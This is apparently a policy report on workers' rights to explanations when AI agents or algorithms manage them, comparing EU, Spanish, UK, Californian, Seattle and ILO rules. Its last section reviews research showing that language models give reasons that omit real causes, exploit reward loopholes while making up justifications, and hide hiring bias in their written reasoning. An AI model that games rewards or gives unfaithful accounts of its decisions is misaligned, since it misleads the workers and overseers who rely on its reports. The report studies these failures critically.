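A conventional dispatch program can obey these rules by not having a field for mood, but compliance is harder for an agent that reads messages. If Ines writes that she is exhausted and close to tears after a customer shouted at her, the agent processes data about her emotional state by reading the message. Read literally, the ban applies even if the agent would use the information to give her the evening off. A platform could filter out such messages or send them to a human, but the filter would also have to read them.

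The directive might also miss a system that does harm without inferring anything. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A system that treats every absence alike can punish strikers without predicting a strike. The two-yearly evaluation is more likely to catch this than Article 7 is.

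### What representatives and authorities receive

Much of the most detailed information goes to "workers' representatives" rather than to Ines herself. These are union officials or people elected by the workforce.

| Information | Courier | Workers' representatives | Public authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the systems work | Short version automatically, full version on request | Full version before the platform uses or changes a system, and on request | Full version on request |
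| Assessment of risks to personal data | The platform asks for her views | A copy | Data protection authorities can demand it under the GDPR |
| Two-yearly evaluation | On request | Automatically | On request |
| Plans for new systems or major changes | Only if there are no representatives | Information and consultation | None under these articles |
| Number of workers, their contracts and any subcontractors | No | Yes, with an update every six months | Yes, with an update every six months |
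| Average hours and income | No | On request | On request |

(Countries may let small and medium-sized platforms update the figures once a year.)

Representatives may bring in an expert of their choice when they need one to form an opinion on a planned system. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's proportionate expenses. This partly meets Edwards and Veale's objection that rights to information leave individuals with all the work. However, this right covers only consultation about new systems and major changes, so Ines cannot use it to make the platform pay for an expert to review her suspension.

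Self-employed couriers have weaker rights. Their representatives can see how the systems work and can ask for a review on a courier's behalf, but only where data protection is concerned. The directive doesn't give these representatives a right to consultation or to an expert at the platform's expense.

Nobody listed in the table receives the decisions themselves in bulk. A union can learn that a platform's couriers in France average 22 hours a week, but not how often the software suspended each of them. It can ask members to transfer their data to it, or it can go to court. Courts must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential evidence, as long as they can protect it. Court-ordered disclosure seems more promising than the individual rights for anyone who wants to see an agent's full record, though it requires a lawsuit.

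Data protection authorities enforce the rules on algorithmic management that concern personal data, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Platforms may not dismiss anyone for using these rights. If a courier presents facts suggesting that a platform did so, the platform must prove that it had another reason. Platforms must also provide a private channel where couriers can talk to each other and to their representatives, and may not read the messages. Couriers who never share a workplace would otherwise struggle to find out that they had been treated in the same way.

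### Who counts as a platform

A business is a digital labour platform only if its service meets four requirements. The table applies them to a meal delivery app, a site where AI agents hire people for single tasks, and a shop like Andon Market, assuming the work takes place in the EU.

| Requirement | Delivery app | Site where agents hire people | Agent-run shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works at least partly at a distance, by electronic means | Yes | Yes | Only if it also sells online |
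| It responds to a request from a recipient | Yes, the customer | Yes, probably the business behind the agent | Arguably |
| Organising individuals' paid work is a necessary and essential part of it | Yes | Depends on the site | No |
| It involves automated monitoring or decision-making | Yes | Usually | Yes |

A delivery app is the standard case under the directive. It is still covered if the courier's contract is with a subcontractor, because member states must ensure that people who work through intermediaries get the same protection.

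The task site meets the condition about electronic means. The preamble mentions sites that hand out small online tasks to a crowd, so even a very small job can count. An agent cannot be a party to a contract under current law, so the recipient of the service is presumably the business that deploys the agent.

It can be hard to tell whether a site organises the work. According to the preamble, it must play at least a significant role in matching demand with an individual who has a contract with the platform or an intermediary and is available for a specific task. A site that only advertises offers or lists the people available in an area does not count. When Luna found painters on Yelp, it was using something close to such a list. A site that ranks the painters, sends the agent a shortlist, holds the payment and blocks anyone whose rating falls below four stars plainly organises the work.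 Many sites will be somewhere in between, and an operator that wants to avoid the directive has a reason to do less.

A site that ranks people by their ratings also meets the requirement of automated monitoring or decision-making. The directive covers systems that an outside company runs for the platform, but an agent that rejects a painter on the client's behalf works for the client. The painter could get a full answer from the site about how its ranking works and still not learn why the agent chose someone else. Rejected borrowers were in a similar position before the SCHUFA ruling, when the bank made the decision and another company had the explanation. Using a platform does not make the client one, so the painter would have to rely on the GDPR instead.

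The shop meets the automation requirement more fully than most delivery apps, but it falls outside the definition of a platform because its customers come to buy books and candles rather than to request a service. A shop assistant works the hours on the rota whether or not anybody comes in, and no one matches her with a particular customer's request. The directive also protects platforms' employees, so her being an ordinary employee would not exclude her. A cleaning company that takes bookings online and uses software to send its employed cleaners to each address could well be a platform. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, an article for the law firm Littler, Parekh and Bell expect the definition to reach beyond the businesses people usually think of as platforms.

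The definition excludes services whose main purpose is to share assets, such as short-term rentals, and sites where private individuals resell goods. It also produces an odd result. A courier gets written reasons when a simple program helps to suspend her for a week, while a shop assistant whom an AI agent recommends for dismissal gets none under this directive. (The European Parliament has looked at extending similar rules to all workers.)

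### Which countries met the deadline

All but four of the EU's 27 members missed the deadline, according to Stawiska's EUobserver article *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). The Hungarian journalist Haász (2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted three, omitting Lithuania, whose parliament voted that day.

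The count of four may be too high, because the directive required laws to be in force by 2 December and 15min's *Nuo sausio* gives January as the start of Lithuania's new rules. Haász reports that about ten other countries had finished public consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had partly complied.

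Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Finland's government put a draft out for comment in July, but the working group of officials, employers and unions had failed to agree on it, according to Valtioneuvosto's *Luonnos uudesta alustatyölaista lausuntokierrokselle* (2026). On deadline day the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported. Governments that miss the deadline can be fined. In 2025 the EU's top court made Germany pay €34 million for delaying a law on whistleblowers.

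Italy and Lithuania have approached disclosure rather differently. Italy's Decree 208/2026 took effect on the day of the deadline, according to NT+ Lavoro's *Piattaforme, subordinazione fino a prova contraria* (2026). The draft that the Italian cabinet examined in July, which Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Lavoro* quotes, was more specific than the directive in several ways:

| | Directive | Italian draft, July 2026 |
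|---|---|---|
| Form of an explanation | Oral or written | Written |
| Time limit for an explanation | Without undue delay | 15 days from the request |
| If no human decided on a suspension or dismissal | Correction or compensation if the person's rights were infringed | The decision is void |

The last of these could matter most, because if a closed account counts as never having closed, a platform gains nothing by showing afterwards that a human would have agreed with the software. The 15-day limit is easier to enforce than "undue delay", but a platform that could have answered in two days may take all 15. The final decree still requires a person to decide whether to limit or close an account (NT+ Lavoro, *Su accesso e continuità del rapporto non può decidere l’algoritmo*, 2026).

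Lithuania amended its Labour Code instead. A parliamentary press release, ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*, describes the duties in broader terms, saying that platforms must ensure proper human oversight of automated decisions and that workers will be able to get more information about how the systems affect them. The amendments passed by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. Laurynas Šedvydis, who chairs the parliament's human rights committee, said Lithuania was going slightly beyond the minimum. The deputy speaker, Domas Griškevičius, acknowledged that the package had perhaps not turned out entirely as planned.

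The other two countries have also put disclosure into law. In Estonia, platforms must explain how automated decisions affect workers, and workers get more ways to contest those decisions, according to Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026). Under Slovakia's law, the national labour inspectorate will receive figures on the number of workers and their income and hours, as Teraz.sk's *Digitálne platformy čakajú prísne pravidlá, prezident podpísal zákon* (2026) reports. Inspectors may be able to use those figures to notice that pay has fallen, but a courier will not be able to learn from them why her own pay fell.

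### What the critics want

Unions mostly complain that governments are slow to implement the directive and may use it to weaken existing law. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) warned in *Clock ticking for national governments on platform directive* (ETUC, 2025) that companies were increasingly using algorithmic management to exploit workers. In Greece, 14 delivery unions asked the labour ministry in October for stronger protections than it was planning (Simits, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections*, 2026). The directive forbids governments from using it as a reason to reduce platform workers' protection, but those that want to reduce it can usually find another reason. The unions are therefore probably right to watch the draft laws.

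Platforms have objected more to employment status than to disclosure. When the EU agreed the directive in 2024, Uber asked governments for laws that would protect workers "while maintaining the independence they prefer", according to Delano, a Luxembourg magazine. In Estonia, the ride-hailing company Bolt and the delivery company Wolt expected no serious changes, according to *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (Деловые ведомости, 2026). They may already explain their systems well, or they may expect a short document about main parameters to change very little.

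Simet and Bacciarelli, of Human Rights Watch, want the Commission to start proceedings against late governments promptly, so that workers do not have to win their rights "one lawsuit at a time". Their organisation surveyed platform workers in Texas and found that nearly a third had lost access to an account at least once through an algorithm's decision. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. This is quite good evidence for requiring a human to decide before a worker loses access, although Texas has different law and the survey does not show how many of the mistakes a human would have caught. In the group's interviews in a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing might lower their ratings. A review cannot undo that harm, and telling drivers exactly how much refusals count may either reduce or increase their fear of refusing.

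Witzak (2026) argues in *A window of opportunity at risk* that individual rights are largely ineffective when workers are scattered and the platform holds the information. Witzak would put more weight on the directive's collective rights, but these need somebody to exercise them. Parekh and Bell, whose firm advises employers, call the consultation duties "onerous". They note that Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in January 2026 that a delivery area run purely through an app cannot have its own works council, the elected body that German employers normally consult. Irish companies often do not recognise unions. A platform without representatives to consult can inform its workers directly, and this is likely to be the norm for many Irish businesses. Those workers can still ask for the full description of the systems, but the company will not pay for an expert to help them read it.

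Subcontracting creates a similar problem. The directive entitles a subcontractor's courier to the same explanation as anybody else, but the platform runs the software and the subcontractor signs the contract, so each can tell the courier to ask the other. Governments can prevent this by making both companies liable, which the directive requires only "where appropriate". *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes subcontracting as a structural problem in German food delivery. It supports an idea from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, of requiring delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly.

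## Rights of employees outside digital platforms

A shop assistant, warehouse picker or office clerk managed by an AI agent usually falls outside the Platform Work Directive and has to look for similar rights in general laws on AI, data protection and employment. Those laws vary a lot by jurisdiction, and several of the most relevant do not apply yet.

### What the AI Act promises workers

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems of all kinds, reserves many of its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists such systems, including those that employers use to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, evaluate performance, or allocate tasks based on someone's behaviour or personal traits. An agent like Luna, which interviews applicants and recommends dismissals, would clearly count as high-risk, but a program that only fills a rota from availability forms might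 not.

Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives, before using a high-risk system at work, that they will be subject to it. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, also requires deployers to tell people, including job applicants, that such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. An employer could arguably meet both duties with one sentence saying that it uses an AI system to help manage staff, without mentioning what the system decides or what it takes into account.

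Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, where those logs are under their control. For an agent, these logs would be a large part of the decision record. But the article gives workers no right to read them, and six months is short for an employment dispute. If someone is dismissed in January and their case reaches a judge in the autumn, the employer may have lawfully deleted the logs by then, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

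Article 86 is more useful to a dismissed worker. It entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to *Deployer obligations*, a guide by the Austrian telecoms regulator RTR. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

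The right in Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a system's output, so it can apply when a human makes the final decision. If Andon Market were in the EU, the staff member's part in the dismissal might exclude it from the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, but not from Article 86.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right. An analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the article may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR's right to an explanation. But on the Amsterdam court's narrow reading, the GDPR gives no right to an explanation when a human took a real part in the decision. Most employers will involve a human in a dismissal, so the overlap is small for those workers.

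Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it into service under its own name. Andon Labs built Luna around Anthropic's model, so it would probably be both provider and deployer, and in the EU it would have had to make sure that every applicant Luna phoned knew the caller was an AI. A shop that rents a finished agent could leave this to the supplier. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* instead points employers to another part of Article 50, on labelling deepfakes and some published AI-generated text, which has little to do with managing staff.

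### Which of these duties apply now

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, days before most of it was due to apply. The amending regulation, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, postpones the part of the Act that contains Article 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for employment systems. No employer in the EU yet has to give the workplace notice or keep the logs under this law. The amendments are separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, although people call both the Digital Omnibus.

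The amendments left the starting date for Articles 50 and 86 at 2 August 2026. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps that as the general starting date, and neither article is among the exceptions. According to DLA Piper, the European Commission confirmed on 31 July that it would begin enforcing Article 50 on 2 August.

Article 86 is therefore formally in force, but a worker who relies on it today faces two problems. The first is that the rule classifying Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. The worker's lawyer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the annex, which remains in the Act.

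The other problem is harder to get around. Under Article 111, if a high-risk system was already in service before the postponed part starts to apply, the Act covers its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Every system in use today is older than December 2027, so on a literal reading nobody can yet use Article 86 against an employer. The same reading would exempt Luna from Article 50, which the legislators can hardly have wanted, so a court might interpret Article 111 more narrowly. Until one does, an employee who wants an explanation should also cite the GDPR.

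The same provision gives employers a reason to install a system before the 2027 deadline and then leave it unchanged. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) tells companies that older systems will fall under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them. Leaving an agent unchanged will be difficult, because deployers replace the underlying model every few months. When Andon Labs replayed the dismissal, different models recommended different outcomes, so it would be odd for an employer to call a new model an insignificant update. Public authorities benefit less from the exemption, since their systems must comply by August 2030 whether or not anyone modifies them.

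ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the European Trade Union Confederation and industriAll Europe also objected to the amendments' weaker duty on AI training. Employers used to have to ensure that staff who operate AI systems understood them well enough, and now only have to take measures to support their learning. The change indirectly affects the people an agent manages, because a supervisor who does not understand the agent is unlikely to notice when its recommendation is wrong.

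### The Parliament's request, and Spain's example

In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management for all workers. The Parliament's plan would extend much of the Platform Work Directive to shops and offices. Employers would tell workers in writing which systems they use, what data the systems collect and how humans oversee them. A human would have to make decisions about hiring, dismissal, pay and discipline. Employers would be barred from processing data on workers' emotions or private conversations.

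The Commission does not have to propose the law, but it must give reasons if it refuses. Two weeks before the Parliament's vote, it had begun consulting employers and unions about a planned Quality Jobs Act, including on algorithmic management. The Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* says that algorithmic management must be transparent and subject to human oversight, and that the Platform Work Directive introduced the EU's first duties of algorithmic transparency. For employees outside digital platforms, such as shop assistants, the requirement is still only a policy. Even a proposal with universal support would probably take several years to become national law.

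Some countries already have their own rules. In Spain, every company must tell workers' representatives the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm or AI system that affects decisions about working conditions, or about getting and keeping a job. The 2021 "Rider Law", best known for making delivery riders employees, added this duty to the Workers' Statute. The duty applies whether or not a human makes the final decision.

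The word "instructions" suits an AI agent well, although the law predates Luna's line of business. If a Spanish shop told its agent to cut wage costs by a tenth, the representatives could ask to see that order. The provision gives nothing to employees who have no representatives, which is common in small shops. Representatives learn how the system works in general, but not why it chose a particular person. Spanish law separately requires a letter setting out the facts behind a disciplinary dismissal, whether or not software was involved.

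In 2022 Italy required employers to explain to individual workers the purpose, logic and main parameters of automated systems used to hire, manage or dismiss people. A year later, after employers complained about the burden, a new government limited the duty to fully automated systems and added an exception for trade secrets. Italian employers, unlike Spanish ones, could then reduce what they had to disclose by giving a manager a real part in the decision.

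The EU's pay transparency directive, which governments had until June 2026 to implement, also lets employees ask for the average pay of men and women doing the same work or work of equal value. A woman whose agent paid her less than her male colleagues could find this out without seeing anyone's payslip. The right covers only pay, and no similar rule lets her ask how an agent shares out night shifts or warnings.

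### Britain's new rules on automated decisions

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with four new articles, which have applied since February 2026. Before then, employers could leave a serious decision entirely to software only under narrow exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. Employers can now do so on almost any lawful ground, including their own legitimate interests, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

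In exchange, the employer must tell the person about the decision, let them respond, offer human intervention and allow them to contest the result. A British shop could in principle let an agent dismiss someone by itself, provided a human was available afterwards. The Digital Omnibus proposal would move EU law in a similar direction.

Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if no human had "meaningful involvement" in it, and employers must consider how far profiling produced the result. This is close to what courts in Amsterdam and Luxembourg had already said. Ministers can decide by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, so a future government could make the safeguards much easier or much harder to avoid without passing another act.

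British employees can still ask for a copy of their data and for the logic behind a solely automated decision, but the 2025 act confirms that an employer has to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search. This changes little for an ordinary personnel file, but an agent may have mentioned a worker in thousands of messages over a year. Her employer could reasonably refuse to read them all, although it could have the agent search them for her name in a few minutes. British judges may take the EU court's 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account but do not have to follow it.

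Ordinary employment law sometimes gives employees more. A British employee with two years' service who is dismissed can ask for written reasons and should get them within 14 days, whether a person or an AI made the decision. The worker at Andon Market had been there for a few months at most, so would not have qualified under this rule.

### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

In the United States, California has gone furthest. Senator Jerry McNerney's first "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, reached the governor in 2025. It would have required employers to tell workers in advance about automated systems used for decisions about their jobs, and to notify anyone they disciplined or dismissed based mainly on a system's output. McNerney said it would have been the first such law in the country, HR Dive reported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human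 Review of AI Firings* (2026) says that Newsom considered the advance notice too burdensome, and that the bill's sponsors left that requirement out when they tried again.

Newsom signed the second bill, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It was one of nine AI bills that unions had pressed him to sign, and he signed seven. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, notes that union leaders had linked the package to their support for a presidential campaign.

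From then on, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision using the system's data or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) points out that the law covers employers of any size.

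The employee gets a written notice along with the decision. It has to state four things:

- the employer relied primarily on an automated system;
- a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output;
- whom to contact for more information, including a description of the data that the system used about the employee;
- the employer may not retaliate against anyone who uses these rights.

None of the four is a reason for the dismissal. An employee could receive a lawful notice and still not know whether she was dismissed for lateness, a customer's complaint or a mistake. She can ask for the description of her data, which must be "meaningful" and "objective", but the employer does not have to explain how the system weighed her data.

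Legislators weakened the bill several times before it passed. The successive versions, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), differ mainly in these respects:

| | Earlier versions | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| When the employer must send a notice | The system helped with the decision | The employer relied on it primarily |
| What the person can ask for | A copy of the past 12 months of their data | A description of their data |
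| Decisions covered | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Discipline and dismissal |
| Who can enforce it | The state, or the worker in court | The state |

Replacing the copy with a description may be the most damaging of these changes. A worker given a description might learn only that the system counted 17 late arrivals. A copy would include the dates, and the worker might remember that the agent had moved the start of the shift on two of them.

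The law does not define "primarily", so employers will be tempted to say that the agent only advised them. But once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules, which makes that claim somewhat harder to sustain. The employee still needs some evidence that a system was used, and an employer that wrongly denies using one sends no notice. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. A fixed table of points for lateness may fall outside the law, because its definition of an automated system excludes calculators and databases. Unions can also agree to waive the law in a contract that protects workers from algorithmic management in another way.

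### California's privacy rules

A second set of Californian rules, from the California Privacy Protection Agency, provides stronger rights to an explanation but covers fewer people. The agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology* gives their effective date as 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use automated technology for important decisions, such as those about hiring, pay, the allocation of work and dismissal, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the parts about that technology.

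A business must give people a plain-language notice before it uses the technology on them. According to the National Law Review, an earlier draft would have required this notice to explain the system's logic, but the final rules require that explanation only when a person asks. An employee who asks should also learn what the system produced in her case and how the business used it. This is fairly close to what an employer might tell her under the GDPR.

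California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that they do not cover decisions in which a reviewer can interpret the output, weighs it with other information and has the authority to change the result. SB 947 will require a human to check dismissals that rely primarily on a system. Careful review gives the employee a better chance of a fair decision, but it may also take the employer outside the privacy rules. The employer would then have to give the employee only a notice without reasons, instead of an explanation of the system's logic, which would make the decision harder to understand.

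The privacy rules also leave out most small employers. They apply to businesses with yearly revenue above roughly $26.6 million and to some others that handle or sell a lot of personal data.

An analysis for the California Legislature (2026) mentions that state law already entitles employees of large warehouses to a written description of their quotas. The description must include what may happen to a worker who misses the target, and workers can also ask for their own recent speed data. A rule like this works well for a number that a manager or a program has fixed in advance, but when an agent judges someone to be "generally unreliable", there is no quota to describe.

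In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Merchant (2026) jokes that these laws are also some of the only ones. He quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, who says employers' use of monitoring and algorithmic management has "literally no rules of the road". This is slightly exaggerated for California, where rules against discrimination by automated employment systems took effect in October 2025, but it is a fair description of most other states.

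### Seattle and the new international convention

Some of the strongest American rights belong to people who are not employees. Seattle's ordinance on deactivation, in force since January 2025, covers workers for large delivery and gig apps. The company must normally give 14 days' notice before closing someone's account, state the reasons and hand over the records it relied on. A human must review the decision, and the worker can challenge it. A courier gets much of the decision record without asking, while a shop assistant in the same city has no equivalent right.

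The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, has also focused on platforms. On 12 June 2026 it adopted Convention No. 193, which Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls the first global treaty with binding standards for gig work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to EPLO (2026), a public law organisation whose ambassador attended. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) explains that the treaty covers platform workers whether or not they are employees.

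*ILO Adopts First Binding Global Standards for Gig Workers* (Particle.news, 2026) reports that the convention obliges platforms to disclose how automated systems affect work and pay. It does nothing for employees outside platforms. Even for platform workers, it creates no enforceable rights until countries ratify it and write it into their own law, and the ILO cannot enforce it directly. It may still matter in countries that have no rules, because unions there can cite it.

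### What Luna's employees could demand today

In December 2026, an employee at Andon Market is entitled to little information about Luna's decisions. California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, and no law yet requires Andon Labs to explain Luna's part in a dismissal. The privacy rules start in January 2027, but Andon Labs is probably too small for them to apply. SB 947 starts in July 2027.

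The most useful right applies whether or not AI is involved. Current and former employees in California can inspect and copy their personnel records about their performance or any grievance, and the employer normally has 30 days to produce them. The dismissed worker could therefore ask for the attendance log and any written warning, which might settle whether a warning ever existed. Luna's written recommendation probably counts as a record of performance too. The messages from the staff member who steered Luna are less certain to count, because the lab could call them instructions to software.

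Employees can also ask for the pay scale for their job. This would help a woman who suspects that Luna pays her less, though it would not show what her colleagues earn. Under the October 2025 rules on discrimination, employers must keep data from automated systems for four years, but she would probably need a lawyer or a state agency to obtain those data.

SB 947 would have improved the dismissed worker's position if it had applied. Andon Labs would have had to send a notice or show that it did not rely primarily on Luna. The law defines an employee's data as any information that relates to the employee, however the employer obtained it. The staff member's remark about an earlier warning fits that definition, and Luna used it. A description of the worker's data would therefore have had to include the remark, and the worker could then have said whether it was true. However, the description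 would have arrived after the dismissal, when the lab would have been harder to persuade.

SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal, so it would not help job applicants. It also does not require anyone to tell employees in advance that an agent will manage them.

### The five layers compared

The table covers ordinary employees, so it leaves out Seattle's ordinance and the ILO's convention. "Automated" means that no human took a meaningful part in the decision. Spanish employees also have the rights in the EU column.

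| Layer | EU | Spain's additions | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | In force for automated decisions; adopted but not yet applicable for other high-risk uses | In force, through representatives | In force for automated decisions | Adopted but not yet applicable; larger companies only |
| Main parameters | In force for automated decisions | In force, through representatives | In force for automated decisions | Adopted but not yet applicable; larger companies only |
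| Statement of reasons | In force for automated decisions; adopted but probably not yet applicable for others | In force for disciplinary dismissals | In force for automated decisions, and for dismissals after two years' service | Adopted but not yet applicable; larger companies only |
| Decision record | In force for the employee's own data; absent for the rest | Absent | In force for the employee's own data, after a reasonable search; absent for the rest | In force for personnel records; a description of the data used is adopted but not yet applicable |
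| Pooled records | In force for average pay by sex, where countries have implemented the directive; otherwise absent | Absent | Absent, apart from pay-gap figures that large employers publish | Absent |

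## Whether an agent's stated reasons match the causes of its decision

An employer that owes someone reasons for an agent's decision will probably start by copying what the agent wrote. Luna listed four grounds for dismissing the worker at Andon Market, and all four may be true. But a language model can write true and sensible reasons that did not cause its decision, or were only part of the cause.

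### Faithful, plausible and incomplete

A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced a decision. The usual test is to change one factor, leave everything else as it was, and see how often the agent still reaches the same decision. If the change makes a large difference, the factor belongs in the explanation. The garden centre's letter to Marta, whose hours an agent had cut, includes this test.

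An explanation is plausible if its reader finds it convincing. "You were late too often" is plausible because shops often dismiss people for lateness. "A colleague told the agent to look for its own handbook" is closer to what prompted this dismissal, though it sounds absurd as a reason for losing a job.

An explanation can also be true but incomplete. A coworker quoted in Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) agreed that the dismissed worker had been unreliable, and Luna is unlikely to have recommended dismissing someone punctual, so the four grounds probably mattered. But the same lateness had gone on for weeks without consequences, so something else must explain why Luna recommended dismissal when it did.

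Removing one factor at a time misses both causes when either is enough to produce the decision on its own, as was nearly the case with Marta's cancellations and the mistaken note about Saturdays. The tester then has to remove the two factors together as well as separately.

### How a model writes a reason

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on all the text before it. When somebody asks an agent why it recommended a dismissal, it produces the answer the same way, reading the file and its own recommendation and then writing something that fits. The recommendation is the only written record of the calculations behind it, so the model has to reconstruct its reasons, much as a colleague would after reading the same file.

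*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose explanation of its arithmetic didn't match how it did the arithmetic. The researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the two together gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learned this explanation from textbooks, and had separately learned the method it used.

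Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps because the model then works from that text, so the written reasoning can shape the answer. But a model can also take account of something without writing it down. A deployer may not have the full reasoning either, since developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have often given customers only a summary.

Models seem to have some access to their own workings. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to make choices such as which flat to buy, using randomly generated weights for each feature. The weights never appeared in the text it saw. The model could then report them with moderate accuracy, and further training improved its reports, even on choices it had not practised explaining. An employer would find this result hard to use today, because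 the researchers checked the model's reports against weights they already knew, and nobody has a list of the weights behind Luna's decisions.

An agent asked for its reasons may also be running on a different model from the one that made the decision. A KQED producer questioned Luna for a podcast released in December, by which time Andon Labs had apparently switched Luna to a newer model. Luna's current account of the August decision therefore probably comes from a model that took no part in it and can rely only on the notes.

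### Planting a cue

Researchers can measure how often a model's stated reasons leave out a cause of its answer by supplying the cause themselves. They ask a question with several possible answers, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of them. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

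*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), an Anthropic paper, used this design. The researchers added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard tests of knowledge. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another hid the answer in the question's metadata. The researchers corrected for models sometimes switching answers by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

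The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The models also mentioned the hint less often on the harder of the two tests. When a hint presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access to a computer system, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%, so neither model reliably disclosed the kind of cause an employer would most want to know about.

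The same researchers trained models on tasks with a deliberate loophole, such as a marking scheme that rewarded a certain wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the loophole in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six tasks, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time and often made up a justification for the wrong answer.

The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used different cues and a different scoring method, and found that R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar DeepSeek model that does not reason before answering. Writing the reasoning first therefore seems to help a lot, but explanations that mention the real cause only about six times in ten would give a worker little reassurance.

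METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objected that these hints are too easy, because a model can copy the answer from one without needing to write about it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR made the hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing to use them. The written reasoning then almost always showed that the model had used the hint. This is a good reason to trust an agent's reasoning about a difficult schedule, where it has to work through 20 people's availability in writing. It is less reason to trust the agent's reasoning about the dismissal, because the agent can use a fact like "This person has already had a written warning" without working anything out, as with the easy hints that models often leave unmentioned.

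An experiment on hiring is closer to the decisions this report covers. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several commercial and open models CVs that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or sex. Simple prompts produced little bias. When the prompts included realistic details, such as the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. The bias also appeared when the only clue was a detail such as the applicant's college. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias, so a rejected man who asked for the reasons would have read about his qualifications instead.

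This line of research began with weaker models. In 2023, Turpin, Michael, Perez and colleagues reported in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that crude tricks, such as making "A" the right answer in every worked example, could steer the answers of GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers swayed in this way, and only one mentioned the trick.

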